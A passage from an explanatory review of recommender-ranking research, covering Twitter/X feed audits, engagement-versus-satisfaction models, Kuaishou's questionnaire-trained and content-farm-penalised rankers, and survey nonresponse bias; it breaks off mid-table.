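The researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online marketplace for paid survey work. All of them said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had chosen for them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in a single random order. More than half took part more than once, so the data cover 1,730 pairs of feeds.

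For each tweet, participants reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If they considered the tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, said whether it attacked the side opposed to the author's, and said how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but people might have seen those posts simply because they followed angry accounts. Comparing the ranked list with the chronological one separates the ranker's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow.

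Milli and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings over each list, took the difference between the lists, and divided the average difference by the standard deviation across participants' chronological feeds. On this measure, the ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. In the raw ratings, which ran from 0 for "not at all" to 4 for "extremely", average anger was 0.35 in the chronological list and about 0.55 in the ranked one. Both averages are low because most tweets in both lists expressed no anger.

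The contrast is easier to see in political tweets. The supplement to the study's preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), gives the raw percentages. Participants saw at least some anger in 62% of the political tweets the ranker chose and 52% of those in the chronological list. They saw hostility to the opponents of the tweet's author in 44% of the ranker's political tweets and 37% of the chronological ones. The ranker's political tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their own political opponents.

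Participants were hardly more satisfied with the ranked feed. They wanted 65% of its tweets and 63% of those in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The result reversed for political tweets. Participants did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when they have the ranked feed.

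Readers reported feeling happier with Twitter's ranked feed, but also more angry, sad and anxious. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less of the other three emotions, since platforms test their rankers partly on whether people come back. Twitter's ranker evidently selected tweets that people enjoyed as well as tweets that upset them.

### A third feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets became the "stated preference" feed, with ties broken at random. The researchers trained no model and used each person's answers only to re-rank that person's tweets.

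The researchers also tested a variant that subtracted half a point from any tweet containing hostility toward its author's opponents. A hostile tweet that the participant wanted still scored 0.5, so it ranked above a harmless one they felt indifferent about. The penalty therefore changed the order only among tweets that had received the same answer. The table shows how much each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

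| | Twitter's ranked feed | Stated preference feed | Stated preference feed with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feelings about the reader's opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

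Ranking by stated preference removed about three-quarters of the anger that Twitter's ranker had added, and most of the added partisanship and hostility. The re-ranked feed was still slightly angrier than the chronological one. Participants' satisfaction rose by 1.1 standard deviations, but a rise was inevitable because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they used to measure satisfaction. The changes in anger and hostility are more informative because the ranking did not directly use participants' ratings of either.

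However, the stated preference feed contained a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side, and a smaller share from the other side, than either of the feeds it drew on. It was less hostile almost entirely because it included fewer attacks on the reader's side, so readers seem to have objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed and 33% in the stated preference feed.

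Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. They attributed the bias to quick, automatic reactions. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side more deliberately. If so, users' survey answers will also reflect that bias.

The hostility penalty halved the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents, to 17%, without increasing the share from the reader's own side. Measured satisfaction did not fall, partly because the scale was so coarse. Participants said "yes" to almost two-thirds of the tweets, which left many of them with more wanted tweets than the feed could hold. Someone who loved a hostile joke and mildly liked a photograph would have answered "yes" to both, so replacing the joke with the photograph would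 not have changed the score. A finer scale might have shown a drop in satisfaction.

The penalty also added a value that the researchers chose. Participants had said which tweets they wanted, but the study did not ask them whether hostile tweets should rank lower in a tie. Many people might accept that rule.

### From survey answers to a working feed

Nobody used the third feed. Participants rated individual tweets in a paid survey, and the researchers then calculated what a different selection would have contained. The study therefore provides no evidence about how long people would have spent on such a feed, whether they would have returned, or how they would have felt about their opponents after a month.

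The small pool of tweets also limits the result. Twitter's ranker had already chosen about half of them, and Milli and colleagues note that civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. With thousands of candidates, a stated preference feed might include tweets from the other side that the reader is glad to see, or it might equally fill all ten places with agreeable tweets from the reader's own side.

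The simulation used people's actual answers, whereas a real platform would have to predict the answers for tweets that nobody had rated. If those predictions were as weak as the ones that one company described to Cunningham and colleagues, a deployed version would probably remove much less of the anger.

Participants rated a tweet's anger and hostility just before they said whether they wanted more like it, which may have made them more critical than they are when scrolling. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and only 188 of the 806 leaned right. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, and its judgements matched the participants' in showing that Twitter's ranker favoured anger, partisanship and hostility. Those findings therefore do not depend on the participants' own reading of the tweets, but GPT-4 could not be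 used to check what the participants wanted.

### How a feed can hold people longer and serve them worse

People spend more time on a feed whose political posts they like less, which is puzzling only if time spent is a good measure of satisfaction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which it often isn't. The paper compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. The platform in the model wants users to be happy but goes wrong because it judges their happiness by what they consume.

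The model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats its judgment as the user's real interest. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
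- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives:

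average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative. As a made-up example, suppose an item is worth 2 and the alternative use of the time is worth 1.

| Chance of still wanting more (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
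| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 5 items to 10 while the user's benefit falls from 5 to 0. At the next step the user quits, although every earlier measurement had looked like progress. In the last row, the platform has instead found content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions again last 10 items, but now the user's benefit is 10. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

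Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. An exciting video may be both harder to leave and more worth watching, in which case some increase in moreishness can help. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises session length serves users worse than the best available content, either it is more moreish, or it keeps the reflective self interested for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length is nearly harmless.

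Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to check whether engagement is a safe target for a given kind of content, rather than ranking by the answers. For example, a platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference depends only on moreishness. Visits are also informative, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. On that reading, the fall in sessions after Facebook's first "bad for the world" demotion would mean that users had lost something they valued on reflection.

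The model fits the finding that people spend more time on a feed whose political tweets they want less. It does not explain why attacks on opponents remained in the stated preference feed, since participants had said on reflection that they wanted those tweets. It counts only the benefit to the user, so it leaves out any harm to the people attacked. It also assumes that every item comes from the same distribution and that users can accurately forecast how much they will gain from a visit, which someone who regrets every visit may not be able to do.

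### Political skew on Twitter and X

Huszár and colleagues reported in 2021, before Musk owned Twitter, that the feed ranker Twitter introduced in 2016 amplified conservative content. Musk's ownership therefore can't explain that result.

A skew in what people see matters more if it changes what they think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether X's ranked feed does this, in an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had used the ranked feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching the ranker on and the effect of switching it off.

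Switching the ranked feed on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also used X more. Switching the ranker off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed reported well-being, party loyalty or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. However, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-day experiment on X in which re-ranking feeds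 to reduce affective polarization narrowed the gap by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to changes in whom people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts after switching back. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed as the baseline for their audit. If Twitter's ranker had already influenced whom their participants followed, it had also influenced that baseline, and the audit may have understated the ranker's total effect.

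The evidence on opinions comes from the quarter of participants, about 1,200 people, who had been using the chronological feed. They were older and better educated than the rest, and had chosen that feed over the default. Adjusting for measured differences like these did not change the result, but the group may also differ in unmeasured ways. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

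In the browser data, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and those from political activists 27% more common. The tilt also appeared in Democrats' feeds, where the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. Milli and colleagues had found a similar pattern a few months earlier. For left-leaning participants, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked feed. For right-leaning participants, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of the political tweets in both feeds.

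A ranker could produce this asymmetry without being told to favour conservatives, if Democrats argue more than Republicans with posts they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for evidence of this in the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition, caring or concern for nature, and compared them with the values users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranker amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans).

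Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted the user's values, but replies did not, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could therefore cause the ranker to show more of them. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Gregor Wiedemann's reading of X's code, but the data on people's own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

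If they are right, ranking by stated preference would reduce the feed's tilt to the right, because left-leaning users would see fewer of the conservative posts that they had only wanted to argue with. It would also strengthen another bias by showing those users less from the other side overall.

### What X has published about its ranker

The audits treated the ranker as a black box, although Twitter had published much of its code in March 2023. At the time, the ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a post on the blog helloai, lists a weight of about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the author then engaged with. In an assessment for his institute, Leibniz-HBI, Wiedemann wrote that earlier versions of the code revealed a preference for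 Musk's own posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones, and that these could have influenced users' feeds.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to release the new code within a week and to update it every month, as PPC Land reported. X released it on 20 January. In May X added a pre-trained model and a script that finds candidate posts and then ranks them, so outsiders could try the system as well as read its code. The action weights that Social Media Today reported came from the August code.

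With those weights, negative feedback may not protect a user who argues with posts they don't want. A reply had a weight of about 5 and a tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43, so a 1% predicted chance of a tap cancels an 8.6% predicted chance of a reply. If the ranker predicts that a user has a 10% chance of replying to a hostile post and a 0.5% chance of tapping "not interested", the two predictions add 0.50 − 0.215 = 0.285 to the post's score, and the post moves up. If the chance of a tap were 2%, they would subtract 0.36 and the post would move down. The predicted chance of a tap depends on how often people like this user press the button, and someone writing an angry reply may not think to press it.

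Blocks, mutes and reports have the same weakness, because X learns only from people who bother to use them. Milli and colleagues instead asked every participant about every tweet.

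## Kuaishou's fine-tuning on user satisfaction questionnaires

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its ranking model on the few satisfaction questionnaires its users choose to answer. Researchers, by contrast, can pay a few hundred people to rate every tweet in a small sample. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes Kuaishou's system, called EASQ. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that is also used to train chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. EASQ changes the ranker's weights, whereas Facebook's "bad for the world" model only lowered posts' scores.

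### One answer in ten thousand views

EASQ's questionnaire appears at the bottom of the screen while a video plays. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the possible answers are "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". Viewers can answer with one tap without interrupting the video. People with no clear opinion can choose "Uncertain" instead of guessing, which should make the other two answers more reliable.

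The question appears only after someone has watched for at least 7 seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge. This rule excludes people who swiped away immediately, some of whom probably disliked the video most. The ranker can still learn from the swipe, but if a shocking opening shot drives viewers away in two seconds, the questionnaires don't record their reactions.

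Because questionnaires interrupt people, Kuaishou shows them on only about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer, while every view produces a watch time. If Kuaishou simply mixed the answers with this behavioural data, they would have little influence on training.

### How Google filled in the missing answers

YouTube faced the same problem years earlier. In 2012 it began to recommend videos by watch time as well as clicks, because people often clicked on a video and then didn't watch it. Views immediately fell by 20%. But people also regretted some of the time they spent watching. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, described YouTube's solution in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued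 watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would rate videos. YouTube keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google used predicted answers to train a recommender on a large commercial platform that they did not name. The recommender, one of several models that fetch candidate items, used reinforcement learning to maximize a reward that had previously been based on engagement alone. They multiplied this reward by the predicted probability that the user was satisfied, and set it to zero if that probability was below 0.75.

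Suppose the reward for engagement is minutes watched. A 10-minute view with an 80% chance of satisfaction earns 8 points. A 20-minute view with a 70% chance would earn 14 points, but it earns nothing because 70% is below the cutoff. In live tests, multiplying without a cutoff reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not produce a statistically significant rise in satisfying engagement. Adding the cutoff produced both the reduction and a statistically significant rise.

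In the main test, which lasted more than a month, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures depend on another model's predictions of satisfaction, but the actual survey answers also improved: five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Users also dismissed 3.03% fewer recommendations, although the satisfaction model had not been trained on dismissals.

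Li and colleagues say earlier methods adapt slowly to new questionnaire answers because they rely on predictors trained offline or on fixed reward functions. This is not quite fair to Google's system, which trained its satisfaction predictor and recommender together and added new interactions within a day. EASQ differs more clearly in that it trains the ranker on pairs of rated videos, without the reinforcement learning that Kuaishou uses elsewhere against content farms.

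### A separate path for the answers

EASQ first gives the questionnaire answers some weights of their own, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

Suppose, for illustration, that W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so it contains a million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so together they contain only 16,000 weights. A correction this small can adapt to new answers with little extra computation.

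Two networks then use both the main model's output, h, and the correction's output, h_LoRA. One learns from behaviour and the other from questionnaires:

input to the behaviour network = h + fixed(h_LoRA)

input to the satisfaction network = fixed(h) + h_LoRA

A network can use a part marked "fixed" but cannot change that part's weights. The behaviour network can therefore use the correction learned from the questionnaire answers without overwriting it. Likewise, a few odd answers cannot disrupt the main model through the satisfaction network.

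Each network consists of smaller "expert" networks and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given viewer and video. The router can give an expert a weight of zero, so the number of active experts varies. The satisfaction network worked best with fewer experts than the behaviour network, probably because it had so few answers to learn from.

Both networks learn from pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. The satisfaction network, for example, learns to score a video that drew the answer "Satisfied" above one that drew "Dissatisfied". But only the behaviour network's score determines the order of the feed. Without a further step, the questionnaire answers would affect that score only through the small LoRA correction.

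### DPO with a moving reference model

That further step is DPO. It starts from the formula for the best possible model under RLHF's KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to rearrange this to recover the reward from the probabilities:

r = β × log(π / π_ref) + a constant

Here π is the new model's probability for the output and π_ref is the reference model's. The constant is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this to turn preference training into an ordinary loss. For a satisfying video x⁺ and an unsatisfying one x⁻, the loss is:

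loss = −log σ(β × (log(π(x⁺) / π_ref(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻) / π_ref(x⁻))))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For example, with a β of 0.5, if the two log-ratios are equal, their difference is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If training then raises the satisfying video's log-ratio by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, the difference becomes 2, β times the difference is 1, and the loss falls to 0.313. EASQ uses a β of 0.1, at which the same change would reduce the loss only to 0.598.

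In ordinary DPO, the reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Kuaishou updates its ranker continuously, so a frozen copy would soon be out of date. EASQ therefore uses the satisfaction network as the reference and keeps updating it as questionnaire answers arrive. The DPO loss changes only the main model.

This substitution keeps the reference up to date, but it also changes what the loss measures. In standard DPO, the frozen reference preserves the model's old behaviour, so progress is measured from a fixed starting point. The satisfaction network, however, is also learning to prefer satisfying videos. Suppose that, in the example with a β of 0.5, the network also raises its log-score for the satisfying video by 1 and lowers its log-score for the other video by 1. The two log-ratios are then equal again and the loss returns to 0.693, although the main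 model has lost none of its progress.

The loss therefore falls below 0.693 only when the main model separates the two videos more widely than the satisfaction network does. The main model's training signal is strongest on pairs that the satisfaction network already separates confidently. An answer that contradicts the network's usual pattern has less effect, which should reduce the influence of accidental taps, but only slightly with a β of 0.1.

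The reference no longer anchors the ranker to its earlier behaviour, so most of that job falls to the behavioural data, which the ranker goes on learning from:

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × satisfaction loss + λ₂ × DPO loss

Raising λ₂ improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. Kuaishou's engineers have to choose λ₂ themselves, like the penalty weight in a demotion. EASQ also uses the networks' scores where DPO uses probabilities. The derivation of DPO does not strictly cover either change, so the case for EASQ rests on its results.

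### Better answers and more viewing

Li and colleagues first tested EASQ on logged data from two parts of the platform, using videos that viewers had rated in questionnaires. In the first part, EASQ's hit rate for the top position was 47.7%, compared with 46.9% for SAQRec, an earlier method that also learns from questionnaires, and 44.6% for a version of Google's satisfaction predictor. In the second, the figures were 51.1%, 48.1% and 44.9%. The team had rebuilt the rival methods on Kuaishou's ranking framework, which makes the comparison more equal, but Google's method may work better on the system it was designed for. The team also didn't include a ranker trained on behaviour alone, so the results don't show how much the questionnaires improved the hit rate.

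They then removed parts of EASQ one at a time. Performance fell when they removed the DPO loss or replaced the group of experts with a single one, but it fell most when they removed LoRA. Protecting the scarce questionnaire answers from the behavioural data seems to have mattered more than the DPO loss borrowed from chatbots.

The live test ran for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic. The table shows changes relative to the existing ranker.

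| | First part of the platform | Second part of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Kuaishou thus gained engagement as well as satisfaction, as Meta did with its Reels survey. But the gain in retention was tiny, and the test lasted only a week, which is short given that the effects of some ranking changes on engagement at Facebook and YouTube later reversed.

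A check that Kuaishou ran to validate its questionnaire helps to explain why there was no trade-off. Li and colleagues compared viewers' engagement with the videos they rated to the same viewers' average engagement. Engagement was significantly higher than average on videos rated "Satisfied" and significantly lower on those rated "Dissatisfied". Training on the answers therefore pushes the ranker partly in the same direction as training on engagement.

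The check shows that people don't tap at random, but it cannot show that the questionnaire captures something that behaviour misses. If answers and behaviour agreed perfectly, Kuaishou wouldn't need the questionnaire. More direct evidence comes from Google, where Christakopoulou and colleagues found in more than two million answered surveys that people who had watched the same proportion of an item often gave it very different ratings. Some of that variation may be careless answering, but dismissals fell during Google's live test, which suggests that the ratings also contained real information.

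### Whose answers count

Another limitation of Kuaishou's check is that it covers only people who answered. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines nonresponse bias as the difference between the average answer of the whole population and the average among respondents. This bias grows when fewer people respond or when respondents differ more from everyone else. With a response rate below 2%, even a modest difference between the two groups matters.

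Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues' *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), another Google study, reports that about 2% of users answered the surveys they saw, and that response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. A model trained on the raw answers will therefore tend to overestimate satisfaction, particularly among people who rarely respond.

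The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. A second model predicts how likely each person is to answer a given survey, and each answer is weighted by one divided by that probability. In a hypothetical example, a platform surveys 10,000 frequent users and 10,000 occasional users. Among the frequent users, 80% are satisfied and 3% answer, while among the occasional users, 50% are satisfied and 1% answer.

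| | Answers | "Satisfied" answers | Weight per answer | Weighted total | Weighted "satisfied" total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 300 | 240 | 33.3 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Occasional users | 100 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Of the 400 people who answered, 290 (72.5%) are satisfied. Weighting the answers gives 13,000 out of 20,000, or 65%, which is correct. This works because satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if dissatisfied occasional users ignore the survey more often than satisfied ones and the platform has no other data that distinguishes them.

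The weights can also make training unstable. Someone with a 0.1% chance of answering gets a weight of 1,000, so a single accidental tap can have a large effect. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes this high variance and the need for accurate probabilities as the method's main difficulties. Google's team limited the weights to a fixed range, which made training more stable but left some bias. In their live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among users who answered surveys least often and rose slightly among those who answered most often, which suggests that the uncorrected model had favored frequent respondents over other users.

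TikTok has used the same correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen et al., 2024) tested how well TikTok's survey model could identify videos that viewers said they disliked. Given one disliked video and one other video, the model scored the disliked one higher 74% of the time before the correction and 77% after it. Among the quarter of viewers least likely to answer the survey, the figure rose from 71% to 85.5%.

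Li and colleagues mention inverse propensity weighting as related work but do not include it in EASQ. Their main precaution against bias, the minimum watching time, does not correct for who chooses to answer. DPO could worsen the imbalance between viewers who answer and those who don't, because it needs pairs of rated videos. At one answer per 10,000 views, a viewer who watches 200 videos a day would take 100 days on average to give two answers. Unless Kuaishou pairs answers from different viewers, most of its pairs must come from people who answer unusually often. Those people's preferences also shape the feeds of viewers who never answer.

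### Satisfying videos that do harm

Li and colleagues report no measure of harmful, inappropriate or politically biased content, so their results don't show whether EASQ reduced it. The rise in "Satisfied" answers doesn't show that it did, since someone can be satisfied with a false or hateful video. The participants in the Twitter study who wanted to see attacks on their political opponents would presumably have tapped "Satisfied" when shown them.

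This worry predates EASQ. Arab News reported that when YouTube began promoting videos with high predicted survey ratings, it dismissed concerns that this could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. Goodrow later conceded the point, writing that some viewers may report high satisfaction with flat-Earth videos, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them.

YouTube says its surveys show that only a very small portion of viewers are satisfied by borderline content, which comes close to breaking the platform's rules. Ranking by satisfaction should therefore discourage such content on average. But a personalised model predicts each viewer's own satisfaction, so it may recommend more borderline videos to the few people who like them, and they may be the people most at risk from them.

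YouTube therefore uses a second set of human judgments. Trained evaluators follow published guidelines to assess whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and classifiers extend their assessments to the whole site. YouTube demotes any video classified as borderline, whatever rating a viewer would give it. The company says that Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% after it began these demotions in 2019. This is far larger than any effect of the satisfaction models, but the figure is YouTube's own and depends on its definition of borderline.

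YouTube still uses both kinds of judgment. Its help pages list satisfaction surveys among the signals for recommendations, and its public guide, *Recommendations*, also describes the use of external evaluators. In a 2023 survey reproduced by Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube asked viewers about their homepage as a whole, letting them report too many clickbait videos or too many with spoilers. Such questions can reveal an excess of one type of video, which ratings of single videos miss.

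A platform can also ask viewers directly about unsuitable content. TikTok runs a satisfaction survey and a second survey asking whether a video is suitable for the platform. Viewers who answer "no" or "only for 18+" choose reasons, such as that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful or violent. A model predicts these answers for other viewers and videos, and TikTok adds the predictions to the ranking score with weights it chooses. The answers affect ranking through the scoring formula, as a demotion does, so TikTok doesn't need to retrain the main ranker.

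Yu and colleagues report that after the launch, the share of survey answers in which viewers called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%, user reports by 1.75%, and dislikes by 2.57%. Reports and dislikes are a useful check because viewers can make them without receiving a survey from TikTok. The reductions are modest, but they concern the kind of content that EASQ's question does not cover.

YouTube began a similar survey on 17 March 2026, asking some viewers whether a video felt like "AI slop", meaning low-quality material made with AI. Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop in content quality push* describes the survey as a third layer of detection, added because automated systems and human reviewers had struggled to keep up with the volume of uploads. It cites research that classed about 21% of the first 500 videos recommended to a new account as AI slop.

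## Kuaishou's reinforcement learning penalty on content farms

Satisfaction questionnaires don't help Kuaishou with videos that viewers enjoy but the company would rather show less often. One example is videos from content farms, which on Kuaishou are accounts that chase viral hits, mostly with clipped and reused videos of uneven quality. In 2025, Kuaishou addressed this problem in another of its recommenders, OneRec, by cutting the reward the model earned in training for these videos. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the system, which by then handled about a quarter of the requests to Kuaishou's main feeds.

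### Generating a video instead of ranking it

A conventional recommender fetches candidate videos and then scores them, whereas OneRec generates a video's identifier much as a language model generates words. The identifier is a three-part code that Kuaishou assigns to every video beforehand, based on its caption, speech and images and on which other videos the same people like. The first part stands for a broad group of similar videos, and the other two narrow it down. If each part has 8,192 possible values, there are about 550 billion codes for a catalogue of billions of videos.

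OneRec first learns to predict the code of the next video from a user's history. Kuaishou's older recommender had chosen the videos in that history, so a model that only imitated them could not do much better than the older system. The engineers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which OneRec generates its own candidates and learns from their scores.

Kuaishou had used reinforcement learning in its feed before OneRec. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender to maximise watch time without losing too many shares, downloads and comments. They argued that watch time mattered most because platforms compete for people's attention, and that a small loss of shares or comments was tolerable. For OneRec, the engineers wanted one score that combined all these goals.

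### A preference score built from engagement

The P-Score, short for preference score, comes from a neural network with several branches, each of which predicts one action, such as a click, a long view or a like. A final layer combines the branches with information about the user and the video, and returns a single number p between 0 and 1.

Despite the name, nobody asks users what they prefer. The training labels record whether the user clicked, watched for a long time, liked the video and so on. The same number p has to predict all of these labels at once:

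loss = w₁ × error(p, clicked) + w₂ × error(p, watched for long) + w₃ × error(p, liked) + …

The error is cross-entropy, the usual one for yes-or-no predictions, and the engineers choose the weights w. They introduced the P-Score because they considered the usual weighted sum of predictions inaccurate, impersonal and hard to tune by hand. Yet the value of p that minimises this loss is a weighted average of the probabilities of the actions. To use invented numbers, if a long view has a weight of 1 and a like a weight of 3, and a user has a 50% chance of watching for long and a 10% chance of liking the video, the best p is (0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.2. A real network will not reach this value exactly, but the engineers' weights still affect the feed, now through the training loss instead of a scoring formula.

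A high P-Score therefore means a user will probably engage with the video, but engagement can be a poor guide to quality. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) rates videos on a seven-level scale from emotional stimulation to higher-order thinking. The 13 recommenders it tests do well on engagement, but the videos they recommend have about as much depth as a random selection.

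### From a score to an advantage

During training, OneRec generates 512 videos for each of a small sample of users, and the reward model gives each video a P-Score. What matters next is how a video compares with the others generated for the same user. The training method, adapted from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), measures this with an "advantage":

advantage = (the video's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

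Training makes videos with a positive advantage more likely and videos with a negative advantage less likely. The comparison corrects for differences between users, since a reward of 0.5 may be high for someone who rarely likes anything and low for someone who likes almost everything.

Kuaishou dropped RLHF's usual KL penalty because OneRec continues to learn from real viewing data during reinforcement learning, which keeps the model stable. Kuaishou also limits how much one round of training can change a video's probability.

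### Turning the reward against content farms

OneRec beat the older recommender on several business measures, but without extra filtering it also showed considerably more videos from content farms. The engineers set a target for the farms' share of the videos shown. When the share exceeded the target, they multiplied the P-Score of every farm video by a factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model generates four videos, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first comes from a content farm. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.274, so the farm video has an advantage of 0.3 / 0.274 = 1.10. If the engineers halve its reward to 0.45, the mean falls to 0.4875 and the standard deviation to about 0.213, and the farm video's advantage becomes −0.18.

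| | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the penalty | Advantage after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
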